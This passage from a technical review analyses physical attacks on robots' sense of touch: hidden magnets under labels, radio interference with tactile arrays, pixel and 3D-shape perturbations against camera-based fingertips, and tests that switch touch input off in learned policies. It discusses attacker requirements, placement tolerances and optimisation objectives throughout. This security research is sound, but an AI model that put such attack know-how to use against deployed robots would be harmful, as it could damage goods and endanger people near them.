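Both robots were also fairly easy targets because they followed preset paths and used simple threshold rules. Zhang and colleagues adapted the arm's controller from LeTac-MPC, a published system that plans its grip with a learned model, but the version they describe only tightens, holds or loosens. Neither robot used a camera to monitor the task. A robot might have stopped in time if it could see the carton slipping or the vase tilting, or if it checked its touch readings against motor current and joint torque, a defense that Zhang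 and colleagues propose but did not test.

### Where the gripper has to land

A tag works only if the sensor lands close to it. To find out how close, Zhang and colleagues shifted the arm's grasp away from the tag in four directions, in 1 mm steps up to 11 mm, and made 20 attempts at each position. The success rate was above 95% for shifts of up to 8 mm and dropped from 9 mm onwards. Since 19 successes out of 20 is exactly 95%, either every attempt within 8 mm succeeded or they meant "at least 95%".

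This series of roughly 900 grasps is the strongest statistical evidence in *PhantomTac*, but it covers only raised readings on the robot arm. The abstract gives the 95% figure for "real robots and robotic arms", but the paper reports no success rate for crushing the carton or for either attack on the humanoid. The paper describes what happened in those attacks but not how many times the researchers repeated them.

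Zhang and colleagues argue that 8 mm is a realistic margin. They cite a mobile robot with an average positioning error below 6 mm in unstructured surroundings, and industrial arms that return to the same position within a few hundredths of a millimetre. These figures measure how accurately a robot reaches its intended grasp point, but the attacker still has to guess where that point is.

A tag that tolerates an offset of 8 mm in each direction would cover at most 16 by 16 mm, or about 2.6% of a box face 10 cm square. If a robot chose a new grasp point for each box and was equally likely to touch anywhere on that face, the attack would work about once in 40 grasps. Real robots tend to grasp near the middle of a face or the centre of mass, which improves the attacker's odds. Zhang and colleagues suggest covering a larger area with several tags, or placing a ring of them around a symmetrical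 object, but they did not test this, and more tags would be harder to hide.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs no access to the robot, its software or its network. Zhang and colleagues mention that an attacker could tamper with objects in sorting centres or in spaces that people and robots share, or send a malicious parcel. They also point out that manufacturers often publish which sensor a robot uses, and that a copy to study costs a few tens of dollars. The attack requires less knowledge than the patch attacks that need a model's internal parameters.

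Someone with access to a fragile object could simply break it or smear it with something slippery. Zhang and colleagues reply that people would notice such sabotage more easily, while a tag does nothing until the sensor touches it. This is reasonable if the attacker wants the damage to happen later and look like the robot's fault. It is less convincing for a parcel that the attacker sent, since the attack would most obviously damage the attacker's own property. The attacker would then more plausibly aim to hold up a sorting line or make the robot drop something that harms other goods or people.

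A tag is also less flexible than a transmitter. The attacker can't switch it off, change the direction of the false force or correct a misjudged position, and the magnets remain on the object as evidence. But the attacker doesn't have to worry about range or power, because the robot brings the sensor to the magnets.

The claim that people won't notice the tags rests on photographs, and no volunteers tried to find the tags. Zhang and colleagues call the tags indistinguishable from ordinary stickers and, in the conclusion, as thin as a piece of paper. But the magnets are half a millimetre thick, about the same as five sheets of office paper and roughly three to four times the thickness of the labels the researchers list. A person who runs a finger over the label might feel a bump, though in a warehouse where machines do most of the handling, perhaps nobody would touch the label before the robot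 did.

The attack would work most reliably where a robot handles identical items in the same position, as on a production line, but outsiders rarely have access to those items. Parcels are much easier to tamper with, but they vary in size and position, so it is harder to predict where the robot will touch them.

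## Fingertips with a camera inside

The hidden magnets described in *PhantomTac* would not affect a GelSight fingertip, which uses light to measure contact. But the fingertip outputs an image, so attacks on image recognition might work on it too.

As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published an attack on a camera-based tactile sensor, so the evidence about these sensors is indirect. Zhang and colleagues studied only magnetic sensors, and *GhostTac*, by Wang and colleagues, leaves camera-based ones to future work. Research on robot vision has a similar gap. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) includes a robustness test that halves the brightness of the ordinary camera images but leaves the processing of touch unchanged. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical experiments on surgical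 robots, in which attacks on vision cut success rates by 61% on average, but it leaves force input to future work.

### From coloured light to surface shape

A GelSight sensor contains clear, soft gel with an opaque reflective coating on its outer face. A camera photographs the back of the coating through the gel, while lamps of different colours light it from different sides. When the sensor presses on a screw, the coating takes on the shape of the thread, and slopes that face the red lamp look redder than slopes that face away from it.

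For a matte coating, the brightness in each colour is roughly

$$I_k = \rho\,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{l}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction the surface faces, $\mathbf{l}_k$ is the direction of the lamp with colour $k$, and $\rho$ depends on the coating and the strength of the lamp. Suppose a lamp shines at 30 degrees to the flat gel. Where an object tilts the surface 10 degrees towards the lamp, the coating looks about 29% brighter, and where it tilts 10 degrees away, about 32% darker. One colour can't determine the slope, because many different tilts produce the same brightness. Three colours from different sides are enough. Engineers call this method photometric stereo.

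In practice, they measure the link between colour and slope instead of calculating it. Gupta, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor-Invariant Tactile Representation*, describe the usual procedure, which is to press a ball of known radius $R$ into the gel at several points. At a distance $r$ from the centre of the dent, the slope is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{R^2-r^2}}.$$

For a ball 4 mm across, the slope 1 mm from the centre is about 0.58, or 30 degrees. A lookup table pairs the colour of each pixel in the dent with its known slope. To measure an unknown object, the software uses each pixel's colour to look up the slope, then adds up the slopes across the picture to get the height of the surface.

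Some versions also have a grid of dots on the gel, and the software estimates normal and shear forces from how the dots move, as *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (2025) explains.

Many robots skip the lookup table and feed the picture straight into a neural network. *Connecting Touch and Vision via Cross-Modal Prediction* (2019) notes that standard convolutional networks can process GelSight data because the data are two-dimensional images. These networks apply small filters across a picture to find edges and textures, and the edge of a screw thread in gel looks much like an edge in a photograph. Training a network on ordinary photographs first can also improve its results. When Gupta and colleagues trained a network on one GelSight sensor and tested it on others of the same model, it recognised 73% of the contacts with this earlier training and 37% without it.

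### Changing pixels in the data

An attacker who can alter the picture before it reaches the network can use the gradient sign method without modification. The network in Gupta and colleagues' study receives 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so many tiny changes can add up to a large error.

The attacker may not need a new perturbation for each frame. In *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) computed single patterns that each fool a network on most images. They attacked four networks that recognise materials and textures, and changed no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. The most successful pattern for each of six image sets fooled the network on 81.5% to 94.8% of the test images. For one set, computing the patterns took only 231 images. All of these images were photographs, but tactile images also consist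 largely of surface texture, so a similar pattern would probably work on a fingertip.

Tests with random noise are a poor measure of this danger. *Investigating Vision Foundational Models for Tactile Representation Learning* (2023) reports that noise on tactile images quickly lowered a network's accuracy unless the network had trained on altered images. But random changes mostly cancel each other out, so in a linear model with $n$ inputs their typical effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the effect of a deliberate perturbation grows with $n$. With 150,528 inputs, a deliberate perturbation has nearly 400 times the effect of random noise of the same size. A network that stays accurate with a noisy sensor could therefore still fail under attack.

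Gupta and colleagues subtract a picture of the untouched gel from every new one, as *TactileReflex* does. This removes a fixed pattern that was already in the reference picture, but not one the attacker adds later. An attacker with this much access wouldn't need perturbations and could, for example, replay an old recording of a firm, steady grip.

### Interfering with the camera

An attacker can target the camera's electronics without access to the data. The best available evidence comes from *Phantom Menace*, although Lu and colleagues attacked ordinary cameras. An opaque coating would block their lasers and projectors. Their ultrasound attack works only on cameras with image stabilisation, which a camera fixed inside a finger is unlikely to need. Their electromagnetic attacks on the camera's data link are more relevant, because a fingertip camera needs one too.

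In *GhostTac*, Wang and colleagues aimed interference at four parts of a pressure sensor in turn, each time shielding the other three with aluminium foil. The interference affected only the sensing array, where it produced a steady false force, and the data line, where it garbled the messages until the sensor stopped working. A camera-based fingertip has a data line but no such array, so interference would probably scramble its picture or disable it more easily than make it report a chosen force. This is not certain, since camera chips also contain analogue circuits, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier interference attacks on image sensors.

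A scrambled picture could still cause a gripper to make errors. Stripes would change the overall brightness that *TactileReflex* uses to estimate pressure, so the controller might loosen or tighten its grip for no reason. The commercial GelSight Mini records 25 pictures a second, so half a second of interference would corrupt about 12 in a row.

Someone could also tamper with the optics. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a mostly translucent sticker on a camera lens that makes a classifier mistake one type of object for another. The lens in a fingertip is out of reach behind the gel, but the gel wears out and needs replacing. *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson, 2026) reports that the surface films of GelSight Mini and DIGIT sensors began to rupture after about half a minute of sanding or half an hour of repeated hard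 pressing. The paper's own fingertip is much more durable and has a gel cartridge that snaps on and off. In principle, a supplier of altered gels could put a permanent pattern in front of the camera, much like the sticker. Taking a new reference picture after each gel change would remove much of the pattern's effect.

### Changing what the gel presses against

Most attackers would have access only to the object. A printed adversarial patch is useless here because the coating hides the colour of whatever touches it, so the sensor detects only a flat sheet. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) covers a three-dimensional object with an optimised pattern to mislead a robot that has a camera near its gripper, but the coating would hide that pattern too. Cottrell and colleagues, however, describe sensors with transparent skins, such as FingerVision, whose internal cameras record the surroundings as well as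 the contact. Printed patterns, and perhaps lasers, might work on those.

On a coated gel, the perturbation has to be a shape, such as a set of shallow ridges. If $h$ is the height of the object's surface at each point and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to it, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(\theta,\,R(D(h+\delta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

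Here $D$ describes how the gel deforms against the surface, and $R$ describes how the lamps and camera turn that deformation into a picture. The limit $\epsilon$ is now a distance, such as a fraction of a millimetre, instead of a change in brightness.

*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) solved a similar problem for ordinary vision. It used a program that calculates the shading on a three-dimensional object and can trace a network's error back to the object's shape. The program altered the shapes of objects that had little surface pattern, and the new shapes fooled both classifiers and object detectors. A GelSight picture also shows the shading of a surface with a uniform colour, and researchers have already built simulators for it. The gel adds a difficulty because it can't reach into very fine grooves and so smooths away part of the attacker's design.

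An experiment with 3D-printed objects suggests that fine texture can greatly affect how well a network recognises objects by touch. In *Reducing Tactile Sim2Real Domain Gaps via Deep Texture Generation Networks*, Jianu, Gomes and Luo (2021) pressed a GelSight sensor against each of 21 printed objects at nine positions and eleven depths, and simulated the same contacts. A network trained on the simulated pictures recognised 91.9% of the simulated contacts but only 53.5% of the real ones. The overall shapes matched, but the printer had left a fine texture on the real objects. When the team added realistic texture to the contact areas of the training pictures, accuracy on the real ones rose to 90.3%.

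A texture that nobody had designed lowered the network's accuracy by 38 percentage points, but the network was vulnerable because it had never encountered such textures. *Generation of GelSight Tactile Images for Sim2Real Learning* (2021) reports 76.2% accuracy on real pictures of 21 printed objects after training with random textures, so varied but unrealistic textures seem to help less than realistic ones.

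A designed texture also has to keep its shape when it is manufactured. *A 3D-Printable Dataset for Fair Testing and Comparisons of Tactile Sensors* (2026) compares six textures made on three popular printers. Blunted peaks and stray strands of plastic changed the images a camera-based sensor recorded, although the more expensive printers were more consistent. The attacker's ridges would also have to work wherever the finger lands and at any angle, just as a printed patch has to work from many viewpoints.

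### AdvGrasp: objects that are hard to hold

A change of shape can also make a robot drop an object without deceiving any sensor. Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AdvGrasp*, altered the shapes of 20 objects, including a soup can, a banana and a toy aeroplane, so that particular grasps would fail. Their method deforms an object $\mathcal{O}$ by guided trial and error to minimise

$$LC(\mathcal{O}) + \lambda_1\,GS(\mathcal{O}) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Lap}(\mathcal{O}).$$

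Lift capability, $LC$, is the object's weight divided by the grip force needed to hold it. Grasp stability, $GS$, is the largest push or twist the grip can resist in its weakest direction. The last term penalises rough surfaces so that the changes stay smooth, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weighting coefficients. The method reduces lift capability by changing the object's shape so that gravity twists it harder in the gripper, and reduces stability by tilting the surface where the fingers touch.

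The researchers tested the grasps in a simulator and counted a grasp as failed if the object slipped more than 2 cm or turned more than 10 degrees. The table shows averages over the 20 objects.

| Measure | Two fingers, original | Two fingers, altered | Three fingers, original | Three fingers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least grip force to lift 1 kg | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Greatest mass lifted at 50 N per finger | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg |
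| Greatest push resisted while holding 1 kg | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 43.0 N | 27.4 N |

With the simulator's friction coefficient of 0.6, two fingers would need about 8.2 newtons each to hold 1 kg if gravity did not twist the object. The original strawberry needed 8.3 newtons, and the altered one needed 33.2. But with two fingers, 6 of the 20 altered objects needed less force than the originals, and the toy aeroplane needed only half as much. A version of the attack that targeted only lift capability raised the necessary force for 18 of the 20.

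Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also printed original and altered versions of two of the objects, a soup can and a bottle, and added lead balls to bring each to 1 kg. A real two-finger gripper lifted the original can with 20 newtons and the original bottle with 30, but dropped the altered versions at the same forces. The researchers don't report how many times they repeated these tests. The results fit the simulation, in which the altered can needed 32.0 newtons on average and the altered bottle 32.8, so a firmer grip might have held both.

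The *AdvGrasp* experiments used no tactile sensor. If the gripper had one, its readings would be correct, and a controller that responds to slip could tighten the grip until the object stopped moving, provided the object could withstand the extra force. If the object's shape instead caused false readings, the same controller would act on them and could itself cause damage. One set of ridges might both make an object hard to hold and cause false readings, but *AdvGrasp* doesn't test this.

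### Other sensor units and other designs

An attacker would normally develop an attack on their own copy of a sensor, but two camera-based sensors can produce quite different pictures of the same object. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Classification of Vision-Based Tactile Sensors* that designs differ in their sensing principles, their materials and the way they interpret data. Even sensors with the same optical layout produce images that differ in brightness and colour because of their coatings and small manufacturing variations.

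Gupta and colleagues measured how much this matters by training networks on one sensor and testing them on others. They pressed 16 objects against seven sensors and recorded 1,000 pictures of each object on each sensor. Four of the sensors were GelSight Minis with different gels. To compare designs, they used one of the Minis, two other GelSight models and a DIGIT. The table shows the share of contacts that each network recognised. Guessing would score about 6%.

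| Network | Same sensor | Another GelSight Mini | Another design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 96.8% | 36.9% | 24.0% |
| Earlier training on photographs | 99.0% | 73.2% | 48.1% |
| Gupta and colleagues' network | 99.7% | 90.2% | 81.9% |

Their own network receives 18 calibration pictures of the sensor along with each new picture. They trained it on a million simulated pictures, which show 10,000 contacts as 100 different sensors would record them. It learned to recover the shape of the contact regardless of the sensor's peculiarities.

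These results concern recognition, but an attack might carry over better or worse. A pixel perturbation that depends on the exact colours of one gel would probably weaken on another. But attacks on photographs often work on networks trained on different pictures, and an attacker who only wants to cause errors has an easier job if the network is already unreliable. Interference with the camera link depends on the wiring and electronics, so changing the gel would hardly affect it, though changing the camera might.

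Shape is the most likely to carry over because the object stays the same whichever sensor touches it. Differences between sensors currently give some protection, since a network that misreads a new gel may also misread the attacker's ridges in a way the attacker didn't plan. Networks like Gupta and colleagues' would reduce that protection, because the better a network recovers the true surface regardless of the sensor, the more consistently it will respond to a surface designed to mislead it. General-purpose models such as those in *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) could make attacks easier still, because many robots might share one public network that attackers can study.

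## What happens when a robot's touch is switched off

A false tactile reading does harm only if the robot's controller acts on it. The simple force-band controllers in the magnet and radio experiments relied on touch alone, so a false force reading made the robot drop or crush the object. Many newer robots run a visuo-tactile policy, a learned controller that takes both camera and tactile input, which may have learned to work from the cameras alone. In 2026 several research groups tested this by removing the touch input. They mostly wanted to know whether touch improves a policy, and none of their experiments involved an attacker.

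### The tactile-off test

*TacInno* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested five trained policies in November 2026 by replacing the tactile input with a fixed frame that shows no contact and leaving everything else, including the cameras, unchanged. A simulated gripper with a camera-based tactile sensor on each finger had to lift a can or a bottle while holding it loosely enough to let it rotate between the fingers. Each policy attempted each task from 100 starting positions, once with touch and once without.

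| Policy | Can, touch on | Can, touch off | Change in points | Bottle, touch on | Bottle, touch off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacInno-VLA | 88% | 0% | −88 | 78% | 8% | −70 |
| FTP-1 | 94% | 80% | −14 | 61% | 77% | +16 |
| SimpleTouch | 65% | 55% | −10 | 82% | 70% | −12 |
| N0-VTLA | 81% | 77% | −4 | 24% | 22% | −2 |
| UniVTAC-ACT | 27% | 24% | −3 | 49% | 27% | −22 |

With touch switched off, N0-VTLA lost 4 points on the can, which could be chance. FTP-1 improved by 16 points on the bottle, which is more than chance would usually produce. TacInno-VLA, the policy that Li, Lou and colleagues built, still reached the can but never lifted it. An attacker who only disabled the sensors, as Wang and colleagues did by radio, would prevent one of these robots from lifting the can and barely affect another.

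TacInno-VLA's steep drop shows that the policy uses touch, which is good news for its designers, but it also measures how exposed the policy is to interference. A policy can do well at a task without depending so heavily on touch. FTP-1 lifted more cans than TacInno-VLA with touch on and depended on touch far less, although TacInno-VLA had the best average over six tasks, 87.5% against 76.8% for the next best policy.

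Removing touch also changed the grip a good deal more than the success rates suggest. When Li, Lou and colleagues ran the policies on recorded can-lifting demonstrations, removing touch increased the error in FTP-1's gripper commands by 45% and in SimpleTouch's by 84%.

Such a change could matter with a fragile object even if the robot finishes the task. In *SoftVTBench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) had policies pick up and place simulated soft objects, and measured the squeezing separately from the tactile input. In each of the 12 combinations of policy, input and task set they tested, between 0.7% and 24% of successful runs squeezed the object beyond a set tolerance. The tolerance comes from test grasps in the simulator and doesn't mark the point where a real object would break. A tactile-off test that counts only completed lifts would miss this excess squeezing.

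### How much of touch a robot can predict

Li, Lou and colleagues explain the small drops by redundancy. When a gripper closes on a can, the gel deforms, but the robot has itself commanded the closing and its cameras show the can between the fingers. Most of the deformation is no surprise. They split the change in the tactile reading over the next few control steps, $\Delta X$, into two parts:

$$\Delta X = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta X \mid X_t, o, a\right] + \nu.$$

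The expected value is the change predicted from the current tactile reading $X_t$, the camera images $o$ and the robot's actions $a$. The paper calls the remainder $\nu$ tactile innovation, after "innovation" in estimation theory, which means the part of a measurement that a forecast misses.

To estimate how much of the tactile change was predictable, the researchers trained a network to reconstruct it from the images, the actions and a 16-bit code. Later tactile readings could reach the network only through the code, so anything it got right without the code was predictable. Images and actions explained about 63% of the change on average across the six tasks, ranging from 41% for pulling out a key to 80% for lifting the can. Actions helped more than images. For the can, the part that only the code could explain was 48% without images or actions, 40% with images, 23% with actions and 13%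 with both.

In a further measurement, Li, Lou and colleagues trained small networks to predict a code that summarised the whole upcoming tactile change. Networks without any tactile input extracted 97% as much information as networks that also received recent tactile readings.

But all these predictions use the actions that the robot is about to take. A policy still has to choose those actions, and it may need touch to choose them well. For example, the can task had the most predictable touch of the six tasks, but it was also the one on which TacInno-VLA's score fell to zero.

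The timing helps explain this. In the can task, the unpredictable part of the tactile change peaked just before contact and again when the can began to slip, then vanished once the can's movement was visible to the cameras. These moments are brief, but a wrong grip at either one can ruin the rest of the grasp. During training, TacInno-VLA also had to predict the code for the unpredictable part, which taught it to attend to such moments. When the researchers used a code for the entire tactile change instead, average success on the two lifting tasks fell from 83% to 62%.

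### Zeros and guesses in place of touch

Experiments on a real arm support the idea that cameras can supply part of the sense of touch. *FELT* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to generate a tactile image for each finger from a wrist camera's image. Each finger of the gripper had a piezoresistive pad of 12 by 32 taxels. The four tasks were inserting a tube, nesting cups, wiping with an eraser and inserting a triangular peg.

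In 40 trials per task, a policy with cameras alone succeeded 45% of the time on average, and one with real touch succeeded 63% of the time. When the researchers gave the policy trained on real touch images generated from the camera view instead, it succeeded 55% of the time, preserving a little over half of the benefit of touch. Li, Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the camera's view may be blocked and that some properties of a contact leave no visible trace.

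In a smaller series with 20 trials per task, they gave the same policy zeros.

| Task | Real touch | Zeros in place of touch | Policy trained without touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube insertion | 55% | 20% | 40% |
| Cup nesting | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Eraser wiping | 90% | 50% | 65% |
| Peg insertion | 70% | 55% | 50% |

With its touch input set to zeros, the policy did worse than the vision-only policy on three of the four tasks. In total it succeeded in 29 of 80 trials, compared with 36 for the vision-only policy and 50 with real touch. A gap of seven trials could be chance, but Li, Lou and colleagues found the same pattern in 200 trials per policy on another real arm. Their TacInno-VLA policy succeeded in 70.5% of trials with touch and 40.0% with touch off, while a version trained without touch succeeded in 51.5%.

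A robot that loses its sense of touch can perform worse than one that never had it. This is probably because a policy trained without touch has learned to judge contact from the cameras, while a policy trained with touch receives zeros when touch is switched off, the same reading the pads give when the hand is empty. During a grasp, those zeros are an extreme case of a lowered reading. The tactile-off test therefore gives the policy a crude false signal, much like the zero reading that persisted in one robot hand after the radio attack in *GhostTac*.

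### Tasks the cameras can't see

How much a robot needs touch depends heavily on its cameras. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compares policies with and without touch sensors, and with and without a wrist camera, on a real robot that kept its other cameras throughout. In one task, the robot had to pick up an eraser and wipe a whiteboard. Without a wrist camera, touch raised the share of pickups that ended in a clean board from 57% (13 of 23) to 90% (43 of 48). With a wrist camera, touch hardly changed the share, from 90% (28 of 31) to 93% (39 of 42).

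*DexTac* (2026) reports the reverse test, in which a robot hand handled syringes without camera input. When the fingers stayed in contact with the syringe throughout, the hand succeeded in 17 of 20 trials without cameras and 18 with them. In another experiment, removing camera input reduced the number of successes from 17 to 10. A policy that works this well without cameras must get most of its information from touch or from the position of its own joints, so false touch readings would probably harm it more than they would harm N0-VTLA.

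The effect also depends on the type of contact. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) describes policies trained from scratch with random noise in place of force and torque readings, which tests whether the readings carry useful information or whether an extra input merely helps training. Inserting a plug was no harder with noise. When the task was inserting a key, the success rate of one policy, ForceVLA, fell from 42.5% to 15.0%, but that of another, TA-VLA, did not change significantly.

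Touch may also matter more in unfamiliar conditions. When Jing and colleagues changed the lighting or the objects' weight or stiffness beyond the range in the training data, policies with touch completed more tasks than vision-only policies in all six comparisons. Under familiar conditions, they did so in only four. A test under familiar conditions could therefore understate how much a robot needs touch in everyday use.

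### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Two studies from 2026 used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to control simulated robots without further training. The model received camera images, tactile data, and examples or advice drawn from successful demonstrations. It returned movements for the arm and gripper.

*GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. On the Insert Hole task, in which the robot pushes a tube into a hole, the model succeeded in 99 of 100 trials with touch and 31 without. In the example the paper describes, the model without touch kept pressing down, pulling back and trying again at nearly the same angle. With touch, it tried different directions and kept the one in which the gel deformed least.

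*GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares success with and without touch on 19 tasks from two benchmarks. Touch raised average success from 76.3% to 93.8% on UniVTAC, but only from 80.6% to 81.8% on OpenViTac. Six tasks improved, nine stayed the same and four got worse. Most tasks had only ten trials per setting, so a single trial shifts their results by ten points.

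Differences in cameras probably explain part of the gap between the benchmarks. OpenViTac provides a wrist camera for every task, while six of the eight UniVTAC tasks have only a fixed camera. The model could also solve some tasks by sight alone, although they were meant to require touch. For instance, it could tell rough objects from smooth ones because the rough ones had visible ridges.

Both studies include Insert Hole, but their results without touch differ widely, at 31% in one and 60% in the other. With only ten trials, chance could explain some of the difference, but the studies also gave the model different guidance. The importance of touch therefore depends on the whole set-up, not just the task.

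Both studies removed touch from the guidance or the demonstrations as well as from the live input, so the model was working from instructions that suited a robot without touch. Neither study tested a model that was set up to use touch but received a no-contact signal. Such a model might do worse, or it might detect the contradiction with the camera images.

### When touch gets in the way

FTP-1 did better on the bottle without touch, and there are similar results elsewhere. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) tested FTP-1 and another visuo-tactile policy on a real robot with GelSight Mini sensors. On one task, both did worse than the vision-only policies they were based on. They often stopped too early because they reacted to tactile signals that had little to do with the state of the task.

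GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when sorting blocks by weight. In three pairs of trials that Yang and colleagues examined, without touch, the model loosened its grip, saw the block slip and judged the weight correctly. With touch, it took a weak shear signal as evidence of a light block and put a heavy one on the wrong tray. The tactile images in these trials were genuine, so a policy can misinterpret touch data even without an attack.

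In *TacVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the moments when the hand touches nothing. They gave a vision-language-action model (VLA) input from an array of 120 taxels (touch-sensing elements) on one finger, and built a gate that lets this input through only during contact. The robot had to take apart four locked assemblies, with 20 trials each, and retrieve objects from a box that the cameras could barely see into.

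| Policy | Disassembly | Picking from the box |
|---|---|---|
| No touch | 63.75% | 10% |
| Touch always on | 71.25% | 40% |
| Touch only during contact | 83.75% | 70% |

Touch helped overall even without the gate, but the policy with touch always on often approached objects at the wrong angle, grasped them repeatedly or stalled halfway. Kaidi Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tactile input interfered with locating the object before contact, when the sensors pick up only noise and drift. They trained the two versions separately, so the comparison doesn't prove that the noise caused the errors. If it did, an attacker might be able to disrupt a policy with weak interference while the hand is still approaching the object, without having to fake a realistic grasp.

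The gate would block interference that stays below its threshold. However, it opens whenever enough taxels exceed a set pressure, and the radio attack in *GhostTac* raised readings across whole arrays, so a similar attack could open it. An attack that lowered readings could close the gate during a grasp, cutting off touch when the policy needs it.

### Why a crafted signal can do more harm than a missing one

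It would be tempting to conclude from the tactile-off test that N0-VTLA is nearly immune to attacks on touch. The test doesn't support this. Let $v$ be the camera input, $\tau$ the tactile input and $f(v,\tau)$ the action the policy chooses, and let $L$ measure the harm that follows. The test measures $L(f(v,\tau_0))$, where $\tau_0$ is the no-contact signal. An attacker looks for

$$\max_{\tau' \in \mathcal{T}} L\left(f(v,\tau')\right),$$

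where $\mathcal{T}$ contains every tactile input the attacker can produce. If $\tau_0$ is among them, the maximum is at least as large as the harm in the test. The test therefore sets a lower limit on what such an attacker could do, and no upper limit.

Suppose a policy sets the gripper's opening mainly from the camera image and adds 0.05 mm for every newton it measures. In a normal grasp of 2 newtons, touch adds 0.1 mm, and nobody would notice if it were switched off. A false reading of 40 newtons would open the gripper by 2 mm, which is enough to drop many objects. Limiting the input reduces this effect, and Li, Lou and colleagues cap the gel depth that their policy receives. A learned policy can also respond far less evenly, reacting strongly to a particular pattern that never occurs in a normal grasp.

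Clean camera images don't guarantee protection either. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) examined models that combine several kinds of input, though not robot policies. Worst-case changes to one input often made standard models fail, even though the unaltered inputs outnumbered the altered one and often held enough information for the right answer.

The no-contact signal also tests only what happens when the robot misses a real contact, not when it detects one that doesn't exist. In the box-picking task, TacVLA began to lift only after it had detected contact, so a falsely raised reading might make it lift an empty gripper, which a tactile-off test would not reveal.

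Physical attackers also face limits. Radio interference mostly produces stripes or a shift over the whole array, and a hidden magnet works only near one spot. Some attackers may be unable to produce even a clean no-contact signal, so the real harm could be smaller than in the test.

N0-VTLA may have learned to ignore touch, in which case false readings would not affect it. Or it may respond to touch only when a reading is unusual, in which case a false reading could affect it a lot. Either way, the result with touch off would be the same 77%. To find out which is true, someone would have to feed the policy false contacts and watch what the gripper does.

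## How attacks on touch differ from attacks on vision

An attacker has to influence the sensor itself to feed a robot false contacts, whereas most attackers of robot vision only have to put something in front of the camera. The table compares two attacks on vision with three on touch. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues designed the standing patch from the first frames of a task, and Liu and colleagues laid the flat patch under an object. Kong and colleagues used radio to attack a magnetic fingertip, Wang and colleagues used it to attack pressure arrays, and Zhang and colleagues hid magnets under a label.

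| | Standing patch | Flat patch | Radio, magnetic fingertip | Radio, pressure arrays | Hidden magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attack enters | The camera's view | The camera's view | Probably the fingertip's circuit | The sensing array or data line | The magnetic field at the sensor |
| Distance | Anywhere in clear view | Under the target object | Less than 1 cm from the sensor | Up to 3 m from the sensor | Contact, up to 8 mm off target |
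| What the attacker must know | The model's internals and the task's first frames | The internals of one other robot model | A frequency that disturbs the sensor | Effective frequencies and, for aiming, the scan timing | The sensor's response and the likely contact point |
| Quantities controlled | 5,292 colour values | 7,500 colour values | Frequency and power | About six signal settings | Positions and polarity of a few magnets |
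| Size of the change | 18 cm square in real trials | 25 cm square | Readings 9.2 times the true force on average | Averages from 3 g to 127 kg per taxel | About 4.2 newtons |
| Who could notice | Anyone who looks at the workspace | Anyone who looks at the workspace | Anyone who sees the probe | Someone who finds the transmitter | Someone who feels or removes the label |
| How soon harm follows | The robot veers off at the first frame with the patch | When the robot handles the object | Not tested on a gripper | During the grasp | Within seconds of the first force reading |

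Designing the patches required knowledge of the robot's software, while attacking touch required knowledge of its hardware. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks through the physical surroundings can keep working across different models, tasks and software updates. This is only partly true of printed patches. Liu and colleagues optimised their patch on the Long suite of tasks, then tested it on a model called Cosmos Policy. The model's success rate fell from 100% to 8% on the Object suite, but only to 82% on the Spatial suite. A hidden magnet depends much less on the software, because it falsifies the force measurement before any robot controller uses it. However, replacing the sensor with a different type could defeat the magnet even if the software stayed the same.

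The attacks also differ in how much time the robot has to recover. In most simulated runs, the standing patch turned the robot's movement 30 to 60 degrees away from its normal direction at the first frame. The arm was often still on its way to the object, so it could sometimes correct its course, and some attacked runs succeeded after a delay. A false touch reading usually takes effect when the fingers are already at the object. The controllers that Zhang and colleagues attacked needed only a tenth of a second of readings to classify a grasp as stable, and a robot that crushes a carton cannot undo the damage.

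### Why "too small to see" does not apply to touch

The classic attack on image recognition limits how far each pixel may change, as an approximation of what a person would not notice. A similar limit on touch, such as half a gram per taxel, would not correspond to anything people perceive, because nobody feels a robot's taxel readings. A person who picks up a parcel with a hidden magnet feels no extra force, even if the magnet changes the robot's readings.

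The size of a change can also be a poor predictor of its effect. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes an attack on vehicles that combine cameras with laser scanners. Delaying the laser data by one frame lowered a standard object-detection score by 88.5%, although every measurement was genuine. Delayed touch data would likewise contain only real forces, but a gripper might respond to a contact that had already ended.

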